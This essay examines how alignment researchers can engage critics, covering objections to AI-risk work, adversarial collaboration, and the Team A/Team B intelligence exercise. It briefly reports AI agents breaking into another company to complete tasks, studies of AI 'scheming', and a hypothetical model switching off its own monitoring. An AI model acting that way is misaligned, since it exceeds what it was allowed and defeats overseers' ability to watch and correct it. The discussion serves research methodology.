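# How alignment researchers can productively engage their strongest critics

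## Who the critics are and what better judgment means

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. It began largely outside universities. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later brought the subject to academic audiences. Much of the work now happens at AI companies and non-profits. Many alignment researchers believe that a very capable system with the wrong goals could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

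Outsiders have several reasons for doubt. The systems that worry the field most do not exist yet, so nobody can test its central claim directly. The field is also close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers who live and work in a handful of buildings, mainly around San Francisco and London. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to regard the field as they would "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". One donor, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder.

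A field in this position has good reason to want outside criticism. It is less clear which ways of dealing with critics improve its members' judgment, and the answer depends partly on what the critics object to.

### Four objections

The field's strongest critics, whatever their tone, are those whose objections, if right, would require the field to change its aims or methods. Many other critics find fault only with a particular experiment or benchmark.

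Some critics think nobody has made the case for extreme risk. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, is a courteous example. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) grants that AI has real dangers but suspects that "doomerism" does harm of its own. He thinks the catastrophe scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, are sceptical in a related way.

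Alexander (2026), a blogger who takes the risk very seriously, replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument for a ceiling at human level. He adds that abilities rise together. For example, the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast political events best. He also goes through the doubts about further progress that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023, which did not hold up as later models improved. That record counts against Pinker's sense of how fast AI improves, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would lose control of a very capable system, which is the question alignment research rests on.

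Other critics want development to go faster. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary ageing and death. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a person has 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would extend this to 1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the gamble offers (1 − *p*) × 1,000 expected years, which is more than 40 for any *p* below 96%. Bostrom's own models also allow for progress in safety, discounting of the future and the declining value of extra years, and he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

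For many settings of the models, however, the abstract of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) favours advancing quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The calculation counts only people alive now, so a reader who cares about future generations could accept every step and reject the conclusion. In a note at the head of the online version, Bostrom warns that he has left out other important factors, among them the aim of minimising existential risk for its own sake. Others argue for speed more bluntly. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and the startup Mechanize also wants automation to come sooner.

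Other critics say that the field distracts from present harms or serves the industry. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, says that company leaders market faulty, unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while they lobby to police themselves and so escape liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, call the people who fear AI and the people who promote it "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

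In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers that the fear is not a sales device. He cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. But sincere warnings can still lead to rules that suit the largest firms, and Bender and her colleagues can still say that the surveyed researchers share the same mistaken premise.

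The remaining objection comes from people who think the danger is more urgent than the field's conduct suggests. The full objection is that alignment research helps companies race towards dangerous systems and should give way to a halt, though few people state all of it at once. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, as writing that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon was criticising the companies, not alignment research. Research is tied to the race by what Transformer calls safety-washing: executives warn of catastrophe, point to their own safety work, and conclude that they must build the technology before somebody less careful does. The call for a halt comes from MIRI, which decided in 2024 to put campaigning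 for one ahead of its own alignment research.

Some people in the field agree with parts of this objection. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 and asked what mistakes the movement had made. One recurring answer was that it had supported the leading companies and so contributed to a race. Another was that it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI, so it shows that insiders disagree but not how common each view is.

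### Hostility, radicalism and strength

Hostility, radicalism and strength are separate properties of a criticism. Hostility is how the critic treats the people they disagree with. Radicalism is how much the field would have to change direction if the claim were true. Strength is how well reasons and evidence support the claim. Any of these can be high while the others are low, yet people often judge these critics by their manners or by how alarming their conclusion would be if true.

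Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is among the most hostile of the eminent critics. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called Anthropic's chief executive "completely deluded" and effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much of the field, "super toxic". He also argued that OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, were doing what their operators had asked. He blamed the sandboxes, the closed-off environments that should have contained the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

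That is a claim about causes, which engineers can check. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made a similar complaint about the labs' grasp of cybersecurity that same week. One weakness in the argument is that an agent that breaks into another company to carry out its task has not done what its developers intended, so the episode can be a failure of alignment as well as of security.

LeCun made a more general argument in Seoul that October, as Park (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun: AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction*. He said that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over. This is a reason to doubt an overnight takeover, but it is weaker against the slower dangers that some of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* described, such as a gradual loss of human influence, because they don't require a sudden event.

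A critic can be calm and still not offer an argument. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and does harm when it dominates public discussion. But when Cerf asked about Coxon's resignation, Jordan talked about naive 25-year-olds who want to feel virtuous and already have their stock options. That may describe some people accurately, but their motives don't change the size of the risk. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, did better at separating the person from the claim. Marcus rejects the idea that humanity might be gone within five years, but before arguing the point he corrects falsehoods that other people had spread about Coxon's career.

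Alignment's defenders can be hostile too. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he would have preferred a duel, although he answered Pinker's arguments before insulting him. The quarrel continued into November, when Pinker (2026) distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* The two may not be far apart on policy. The narrator of Robbins's (2026) satire, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, observes that both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated, not banned. They disagree sharply about the odds that AI kills everyone. Alexander puts them at 25 to 30%, and Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points".

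Hostility is a poor guide to strength for another reason. People who think AI will probably destroy humanity have good reason to spend years arguing about it, but those who think it probably won't have little reason to join the argument unless the other side also makes them angry. The sceptics who do write are therefore likely to be angrier than sceptics in general, whether or not they are right.

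Arguments about funding have a similar limit. Ough describes how the researcher Parker Thayer traced the people who amplified Coxon's post to donors who also invest in Anthropic. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) replies that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying the attacks on people who warn about AI. Both could be correct. Knowing who funds a piece of work gives readers a reason to check it more closely, but it doesn't replace checking.

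### What there is to gain

Better judgment could mean at least four things, and a method that delivers one may do nothing for the others.

The most direct measure of better judgment is accuracy, meaning forecasts that come closer to what happens. But the forecasts that matter most here are about events decades away, or about a catastrophe that would leave nobody to check them. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy on nearer questions and hope that it carries over.

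Engagement can also expose errors. Transformer quotes a research team that compared studies of "scheming", in which AI systems appear to pursue hidden aims, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. The team warned that a tight-knit group already worried about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Researchers can act on such a warning by tightening their experiments, without revising their estimates of the overall danger.

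Better judgment also includes understanding the other side. One test is whether a person can steelman a view they dispute, which means stating its strongest version in a way its holders accept. Pinker's account of the catastrophe scenarios includes a machine with "perfect omniscience". Alexander says his own argument requires only a machine more intelligent than people, so by this test Pinker has not yet described the view he is attacking.

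Finally, a community might make better decisions about what to study, publish or campaign for, without having to agree with its critics. A laboratory that fixed its sandboxes after listening to LeCun would have benefited from his criticism even if he is wrong about extinction.

This list deliberately omits convergence, a narrowing of the gap between two sides' beliefs, because it can leave one side further from the truth, even though it is easy to measure and looks like progress. Suppose Ana gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 50%, and after talking they both move to 30%. They now agree completely, but Ben has moved away from the truth if the event happens, and Ana has if it doesn't. The table gives the squared error of each forecast, a standard score that counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

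| Outcome | Forecaster | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | Ana (10% to 30%) | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Event happens | Ben (50% to 30%) | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Event does not happen | Ana (10% to 30%) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Event does not happen | Ben (50% to 30%) | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The pair's average squared error falls from 0.53 to 0.49 in one case and from 0.13 to 0.09 in the other, but only because both forecasts moved to their midpoint. The average squared error of two forecasts equals the squared error of their midpoint plus the square of half the gap between them, which here is 0.2² = 0.04. Meeting at the midpoint removes that 0.04 whatever the outcome. Ana and Ben could have done this without exchanging any facts, and an onlooker could have got the same 30% by averaging their first answers.

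Ben's judgment has improved if he changed his position because Ana showed him a fact he had missed, but not if he changed it because he was tired of arguing. Two people who still disagree may also have learned a good deal, for instance by finding a crux, which is a question whose answer would change one of their minds about the main issue.

Four approaches could bring such gains. The first is adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on a test or procedure, often with a neutral arbiter to settle disputes over it, and publish the result together. In the second, the sides work apart. Either separate teams judge the same evidence before confronting each other's conclusions, or a red team looks for faults. The third is scored forecasting, in which both camps put probabilities on questions whose answers will later be known, so that accuracy counts for more than eloquence.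 The fourth is limited engagement. Because engaging critics takes time and attention, researchers would answer good objections but decline most invitations to argue with hostile critics.

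## The case for joint research with opponents

Scientists who disagree usually argue in print, through a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this "angry science". In his experience, critics caricature the position they dislike, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed. Hardly anyone concedes anything in the replies. Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, was still criticizing Kahneman's work thirty-seven years after publishing his first critique of it. In the letters between Pinker and Alexander, Pinker similarly attacked the idea of an omniscient machine, which Alexander's argument didn't need.

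Kahneman's alternative was for the two sides to run a study together, and the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark have since taken up the idea. People who design a test together have to define their terms. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, point out that some scientific conflicts are illusions because the two sides unknowingly use the same word for different things. Designing a test together also commits both sides to the test before they know the result. "We had to all agree up front what a good project looked like," one researcher told them. The same researcher said the usual alternative was to argue afterwards about data that only one side had collected.

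Kahneman also gives a less obvious reason. Researchers choose which experiments to run, and their intuition steers them towards the ones likely to come out their way. This can distort what gets published even if nobody hides a result. An opponent pushes for experiments that could count against the theory. Alignment researchers have particular reason to want this pressure, because people who live and work closely together may share the same intuitions about which experiments will succeed.

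### How a collaboration works

Kahneman first tried this with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, when they disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a convincing reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed a test of his theory, the result went against him, and he found a way to explain it too. He called this ability to explain away unwelcome results the "15 IQ point benefit".

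He thought the explanation was simple. Before an experiment, a theorist reasons forward from the theory. Reaching the opponent's result would take an extra assumption that is hard to think of, so the theorist accepts that the test is fair. Once the result is in, working backwards to the missing assumption is much easier. People who do this needn't be dishonest. As they see it, their only mistake was failing to notice beforehand that the experiment would prove nothing.

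Researchers have since developed a procedure that makes this harder but can't prevent it. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists the essential steps, each of which takes more work than it sounds. The opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle it, work together to gather that evidence, and publish jointly, whoever turns out to be right.

The first step is to choose an adversary. The researchers whom Isch and colleagues questioned advised picking someone curious and respectful, but some of the alignment field's strongest critics are neither. Isch and colleagues suggest that if the best-known champion of a view won't take part, a less prominent colleague who holds the same view may. Alignment researchers who want to test one of LeCun's claims could look for someone who shares it and has less of a public position to defend.

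Next, the two sides choose an arbiter. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a frequent collaborator of Gigerenzer's, needed one because each wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other, and they chose Mellers. An arbiter settles arguments about design, keeps the records and chases people who miss deadlines. Some arbiters in the survey put the two sides on separate email threads and negotiated with each alone. One analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favouring either side.

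Before a joint experiment, both sides write down their predictions. Suppose an alignment researcher thinks that a model that switches off its own monitoring is pursuing a hidden aim, while a sceptic thinks it is responding to a hint in its instructions. They could agree to remove the hint and run the model 1,000 times. The researcher predicts that it will still switch off the monitoring in at least 100 runs, and the sceptic predicts fewer than 10. They agree to treat any result in between as inconclusive. These figures are invented for illustration. People who have to write down real ones will soon discover whether they mean the same thing by "hidden aim".

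The researchers then preregister the study by posting their predictions, methods and planned analyses on a public site before they see the data. Anything they notice later counts as a suggestion for further work. Large projects may also have neutral laboratories run the experiment, and Kahneman heard that some theorists found this loss of control disconcerting.

The opponents then write one paper, with separate interpretations if they still disagree. The protocol that came out of the Hertwig project also requires both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and it allows each to propose another experiment once the results are in. This rule is useful because the opponents then put their ingenuity into designing a new test instead of explaining away the old one.

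Other researchers have adapted the method to disputes that no experiment can settle. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), for example, sets out a template for this. People who disagree about AI risk have also tried a long collaboration.

### Disputes that joint research resolved

The earliest well-known case dates from 1988, and Kahneman didn't know of it when he drew up his own protocol. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had both studied whether people work better towards goals they have helped to set. Erez had found that they do, while Latham had found that assigned goals worked just as well. With Edwin Locke as arbiter, they looked for differences between their methods.

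An important difference was that Latham's experimenters had given people a reason for the assigned goal, while Erez's had briefly told them what to achieve. In the joint experiments, goals that came with a reason worked about as well as goals that people had helped to set, and curt instructions worked less well. Both original findings were sound, but "assigned goal" had meant different things in the two laboratories.

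A better-known dispute concerned money and happiness. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people how they felt at that moment, found that average happiness kept rising well beyond that point. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as arbiter, and the three published the result in 2023.

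This time they looked at happier and less happy people separately, as well as the average. Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among everyone else it kept rising, and in the happiest group it rose faster at high incomes.

They could also explain why the earlier papers disagreed. The 2010 survey asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people answered that they had been happy, so their answers could be used to identify the unhappy but not to distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. In effect, Kahneman and Deaton had measured unhappiness, which does stop falling at higher incomes. Killingsworth's average hid this plateau because it affects only a minority.

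In both disputes, each side had found something real, and the conflict came from a difference in method that neither had noticed. Some arguments in alignment research may be similar. Two teams might report very different rates of deception because one tells its models to pursue a goal at all costs and the other doesn't. The argument over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe is different, because there is no shared data to reanalyse.

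Joint research often ends less neatly. Kahneman said his three earlier empirical collaborations all produced messy results that neither side had predicted correctly. In one, he had claimed that people regret things they did more than things they failed to do, while Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec had found that old people mostly regret what they didn't do. Kahneman answered that such regret was wistful, not intense. Their joint experiment showed that it is mostly wistful but can be intense, so, in his words, "everyone was wrong". He came to see this as a good outcome because it exposes weaknesses in both theories, and neither side was going to concede anyway.

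Kahneman's favourite collaboration was with Gary Klein, and it involved no experiment. Klein admires expert intuition, which Kahneman distrusted, and they spent six or seven years working out when people should rely on it. They agreed on three conditions and became close friends, but each kept his general outlook. Both had to overcome objections from colleagues who didn't want them to work together. Alignment researchers might expect the same, since many of their critics regard the whole field as suspect.

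### What the participants report

Isch and colleagues searched the literature for joint projects between opponents and asked 87 participants in 18 of them what they thought of the process. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied. Most had been adversaries, and three had been arbiters.

The replies were largely favourable. Most people said the work was harder than an ordinary project of similar size, mainly because agreeing on methods took a long time. Most also rated the result above their other work, and nobody rated it below. The most common answer about personal conflict was that there had been none. Of the 29, 27 said they would do it again, although nine of them would want the right partner or question.

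Changes of mind were less common. About 34% said they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some of these respondents said they now knew when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. One person who had arbitrated several projects said they had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but that the results so far hadn't warranted it.

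No respondent said the results had favoured their opponent. Several thought the results had supported their own side, and five complained that their adversary hadn't moved far enough. If participants were judging fairly and some projects produced a winner, one would expect a few people to say they had lost. Isch and colleagues suggest that these projects may seldom produce clear winners, that winners may have been keener to answer the survey, or that people may go on reasoning in their own favour even under strict rules. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it relied on what people remembered and didn't measure their beliefs before and after.

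A larger problem is that every response came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one. Isch and colleagues had found one team that gave up on a joint paper and published separately, but they got no responses from anyone who had started a collaboration and not completed it.

The result depends heavily on the 58 people who didn't reply. If none of them would collaborate again, the share who would is 27 out of 87, or 31%. If all of them would, it is 98%. The true figure could be anywhere in between, and even that range leaves out projects that collapsed without a trace. Projects that grew out of bitter disputes seem the most likely to collapse, so the survey is least informative about the critics whom alignment researchers find hardest to deal with.

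Some evidence suggests that opponents' views grow closer over a longer period. *How Do Scientific Views Change?* describes three laboratories in different countries whose researchers held rival theories of working memory, the small amount of information people keep in mind while they do something else. They ran preregistered experiments together for several years, repeating each one in two laboratories. The senior researchers kept their theories, but each theory had to account for the same growing body of results, so the versions they defended became more alike. Because shared evidence drove this convergence, there is better reason than usual to think it made the theories more accurate.

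### The consciousness study

The most ambitious test of the method so far concerns how the brain produces conscious experience. By one count, there are 29 theories of this. In 2018, researchers who later called themselves the Cogitate Consortium met in Seattle to plan a contest between two of the most prominent theories.

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it widely to other regions. Integrated information theory, from Giulio Tononi and colleagues, holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. Its supporters expect to find the network that does this best towards the back of the brain.

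Leaders of both camps helped draw up the predictions and approved the design. Neutral teams were supposed to collect and analyse the data. But ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the consortium's own history of the project, lists one of Tononi's allies among the leaders of the recording sites, so data collection was not fully independent of the two camps.

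Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They watched for particular target images so that the researchers could separate the brain activity that goes with seeing something from that of performing a task.

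Scanners measured blood flow in 120 of the participants and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Before seeing the results, both camps had agreed on what would count as passing or failing.

| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Mainly at the back, with nothing added by the front | At the front as well | Researchers could read the type of image from both areas, but its orientation almost only from the back. Adding signals from the front didn't help. |
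| How does the experience last? | The back stays active for as long as the image is visible | The front shows a burst of activity when the image appears and another when it disappears | At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long the image lasted. At the front, none of 655 showed both bursts at the predicted times. |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | The front and the back, briefly | The measure agreed in advance supported neither theory. A measure tried afterwards fitted global workspace theory better. |

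The missing second burst was the worst result for global workspace theory. When an image disappears, the person's experience changes, and under the theory the front of the brain should register that change. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain the missing burst, because the front responded strongly when the same images appeared, and other areas responded when they disappeared. The front also seemed to represent the type of image but not which particular face or object was shown.

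Integrated information theory passed the test on the second question, but the rule was lenient. Only one feature of the image had to behave as predicted, and only about 4% of the electrodes at the back tracked the image's duration. The theory's most serious failure was that the lasting synchrony it predicted did not appear. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against the rival theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the test needed, compared with 472 at the front.

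Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* called the result "effectively a draw".

Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously, and he was partly right. Tononi's side accepted that the results didn't support its prediction about synchrony, but then suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than it had predicted. This looks like the clever explaining away of results that Kahneman had expected. Tononi's side also pointed to the shortage of electrodes, a fair complaint that the consortium had raised too.

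Because both suggestions are specific, other researchers can test them. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. A separate collaboration has tried to avoid another result that favors neither theory. Its plan, *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, commits the theorists in advance to a statistical method for comparing their theories across several experiments.

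### Critics outside the collaboration

The consortium presented its results in New York in June 2023. On 15 September, 124 researchers published an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who had a theory of his own, had reviewed the consortium's paper for *Nature* that July. According to The New York Times (2025), he told the journal that the researchers hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain they would test each prediction. In August he posted his review online, and then he helped write the letter. Its signatories argued that the experiment hadn't tested the core of integrated information theory, which implies that even plants might be slightly conscious. They said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation.

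Even some people who reject the theory disliked the letter. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) quotes some of them calling it "so bad" and "unsupported by good reasoning". Tononi and his colleagues replied that it "had much fervor and little fact". Scientific American reports that Christof Koch, who supports the theory and worked on the study, thinks the results inspired the letter, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth attributes it to wider frustration in a field where everybody has their own theory.

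Part of the letter's complaint was correct, and the consortium had the same worry. Ferrante and colleagues write that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, so they tested each camp's claims about the brain. A theorist could therefore drop the claim about the brain and keep the mathematics. Joel Snyder, a psychologist who stood by the letter, added that other theories could have generated the same predictions. That is true of some of the predictions. For instance, several other theories also give the front of the brain a central role, so the result there counts against them too.

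Dehaene and Tononi had agreed through the collaboration on what would count as a fair test between them. They disagreed about the brain, but both accepted that the two theories deserved an expensive experiment. The people who signed the letter rejected that premise, and they weren't bound by anything the two camps had agreed. The study may even have made them angrier, because a prominent contest gives both theories legitimacy.

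Alignment researchers could run into the same trouble. Suppose one of them works with somebody who wants faster development to test how quickly safety methods improve as models grow. Bender and her colleagues reject the assumption that powerful, autonomous AI is coming, and could object that both collaborators share it. Even a careful experiment wouldn't answer their objection, and they might reasonably see it as publicity for a shared mistake.

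Asking outsiders for objections before collecting any data would help with some of this. The consortium kept the first version of its plan under embargo. If it had sought out hostile readers then, it could have dealt with a complaint like Lau's about brain regions while it could still change the design. It still could not have satisfied people who thought one of the theories wasn't science.

A collaboration also can't include everyone. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that these projects take years, cost a lot and cover only a few theories at a time, and that theorists can revise their theories afterwards anyway. With 29 theories there are 406 possible pairs. The Templeton foundation, which paid for the Cogitate study, is spending about $20 million on five such collaborations, or $4 million each. At that price, testing every pair would cost around $1.6 billion.

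Seth told The New York Times that even a successful collaboration could at best change the minds of people with less to lose than the theorists. Lau doubts that even this has happened, and told the same newspaper that the results seemed to have had no effect on the theories. Nobody appears to have measured whether researchers in the wider field changed their views, although surveys before and after the study could have done so fairly cheaply.

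### AI as an assistant

Much of the effort comes early, when opponents try to work out what they disagree about. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models for this part in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026). The dispute was about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display of many faces. Researchers disagreed about whether viewers overestimate that share even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live.

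The models extracted and organised the competing claims from both camps, which helped the team identify the central disagreements. The models also drafted experiments, which the human researchers refined into two preregistered studies. These varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants generally overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses became more similar.

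That is a better result than most participants in the 2025 survey described, but it is hard to say how much the AI contributed. The question was narrow and the experiments could answer it, so the two camps might have converged without the AI. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare AI-assisted collaboration with the ordinary kind. They also suggest that an AI system can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. Critics who distrust AI companies may not see it as impartial when the dispute is about AI and one of those companies built the arbiter's assistant.

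*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) goes further and replaces the human opponents with AI agents. Each agent defends a theory, looks for places where its predictions differ from those of the other theories, and proposes experiments. The system then runs the experiment predicted to be most informative. So far this has been done in a simulation, where a known model of human thinking generates the data and the researchers can check whether the procedure picks the right theory. Real disputes don't offer that check. But the agents have no careers or reputations at stake, and those were a large part of what made Kahneman and Hertwig's project unpleasant.

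## The case for separate competing teams and paid critics

Joint research leaves out critics who reject the assumptions behind any test the field would propose. These critics can more easily join a competitive analysis, in which separate teams judge the same evidence before they meet to argue. Nobody has to agree on a test or sign the other team's paper.

The main reason to keep people apart is that they weaken unusual views when they write a draft together. Anyone who objects has to argue with colleagues, and the wording everyone can accept is often vague. Senator Malcolm Wallop made this complaint about American intelligence reports in a statement attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). He said that experts hedged so carefully that, whatever happened, they could point to some paragraph that had allowed for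 it, while people who disagreed got a footnote. A separate team can develop an unpopular idea at full length and question assumptions that everyone on the official side shares.

A competing team has to see the evidence to do its job. That would be an obstacle in a dispute about AI, because AI companies hold much of the evidence, including unreleased models. Critics without access can only respond to what the companies publish.

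Wallop was defending a 1976 exercise in which the CIA opened its files to outside critics. It is the best-known case of competitive analysis, and people still disagree about whether it succeeded.

### Team A and Team B

Every year the American intelligence agencies wrote a secret estimate of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business leaders, retired officers and other public figures, thought with some reason that these estimates played down the danger. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the agencies predicted in 1964 that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would stop once they had enough missiles to deter an attack.

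In August 1975 the board's chairman asked President Gerald Ford to let outsiders analyse the same data. CIA director William Colby objected and offered an internal review of the agency's record instead. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, later led one of the outside teams. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) quotes a board official who said the review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had to accept the outsiders. Bush agreed to the exercise in June 1976.

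There were three outside teams, all known as B teams. One examined Soviet air defences, another examined Soviet missile accuracy, and Pipes's team examined what Soviet leaders wanted their weapons for. Team A was the group of officials already drafting that year's estimate.

Accounts differ on who chose the critics. The Senate committee found that the advisory board took an active part. Pipes says that the CIA chose him, after approaching two other people, and that he chose the rest of his team. He took two names from a CIA list of mostly officers and defence scientists. He then proposed nine others, and the agency approved seven. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency. That agency took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did.

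Pipes asked whether his team should judge between competing views or argue for a different one. Officials told him that if he disagreed with the estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could. He and his colleagues believed what they argued, so they were not acting as devil's advocates.

Their central charge was "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. American analysts saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed that Soviet leaders did too. Pipes's team gave more weight to Soviet military writings. In excerpts published as the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), the team concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war could be fought and won, and that they sought superiority over the United States.

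The teams exchanged drafts in late October and met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. Howard Stoertz, who led Team A, sat at the back and let his junior analysts open. Pipes recalls that one of them had barely begun, in a condescending tone, when somebody on Team B asked a question that left him open-mouthed and speechless. *Team B Intelligence Coups* (Mitchell, 2006) quotes the CIA official Sidney Graybeal, who compared the contest to a high school playing the Redskins, a professional football team.

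The discussions about air defences and missile accuracy went better. The Senate committee found "mutual give-and-take" in them and thought that both technical teams had helped. The teams had narrower questions, and the argument depended less on what kind of people ran the Soviet Union.

Both sides then revised their drafts and presented their views to the heads of the intelligence agencies. According to the CIA memo *Status of the A Team* (January 1977), Team A still had to finish its comments on Team B's report, and a panel of senior officials who used the estimates still had to evaluate the experiment.

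By then the newspapers were already judging it. The Boston Globe had described Team B's work on 20 October, before the November meeting, and The New York Times put the story on its front page on 26 December. The committee never established who leaked it. Pipes says he gave the Times an interview only after a senior CIA official encouraged him to.

### The Senate committee's verdict

The committee called outside review legitimate and accepted some of the B teams' criticisms, especially on technical questions. It also found the official estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful. But it thought the choice of members had settled the outcome of Pipes's exercise in advance, because his team represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. The team had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the organisers had agreed that it would write alternatives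 to parts of the new one.

The committee also blamed the organisers, who had supervised Pipes's team loosely and portrayed the agencies as doves, although the agencies' analysts held a wide range of views. The CIA had sent junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents.

Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise disguised a political effort to obtain a bleaker estimate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had misled people, so it made sense to choose critics who doubted them. A balanced panel might have reproduced the compromise it was supposed to examine.

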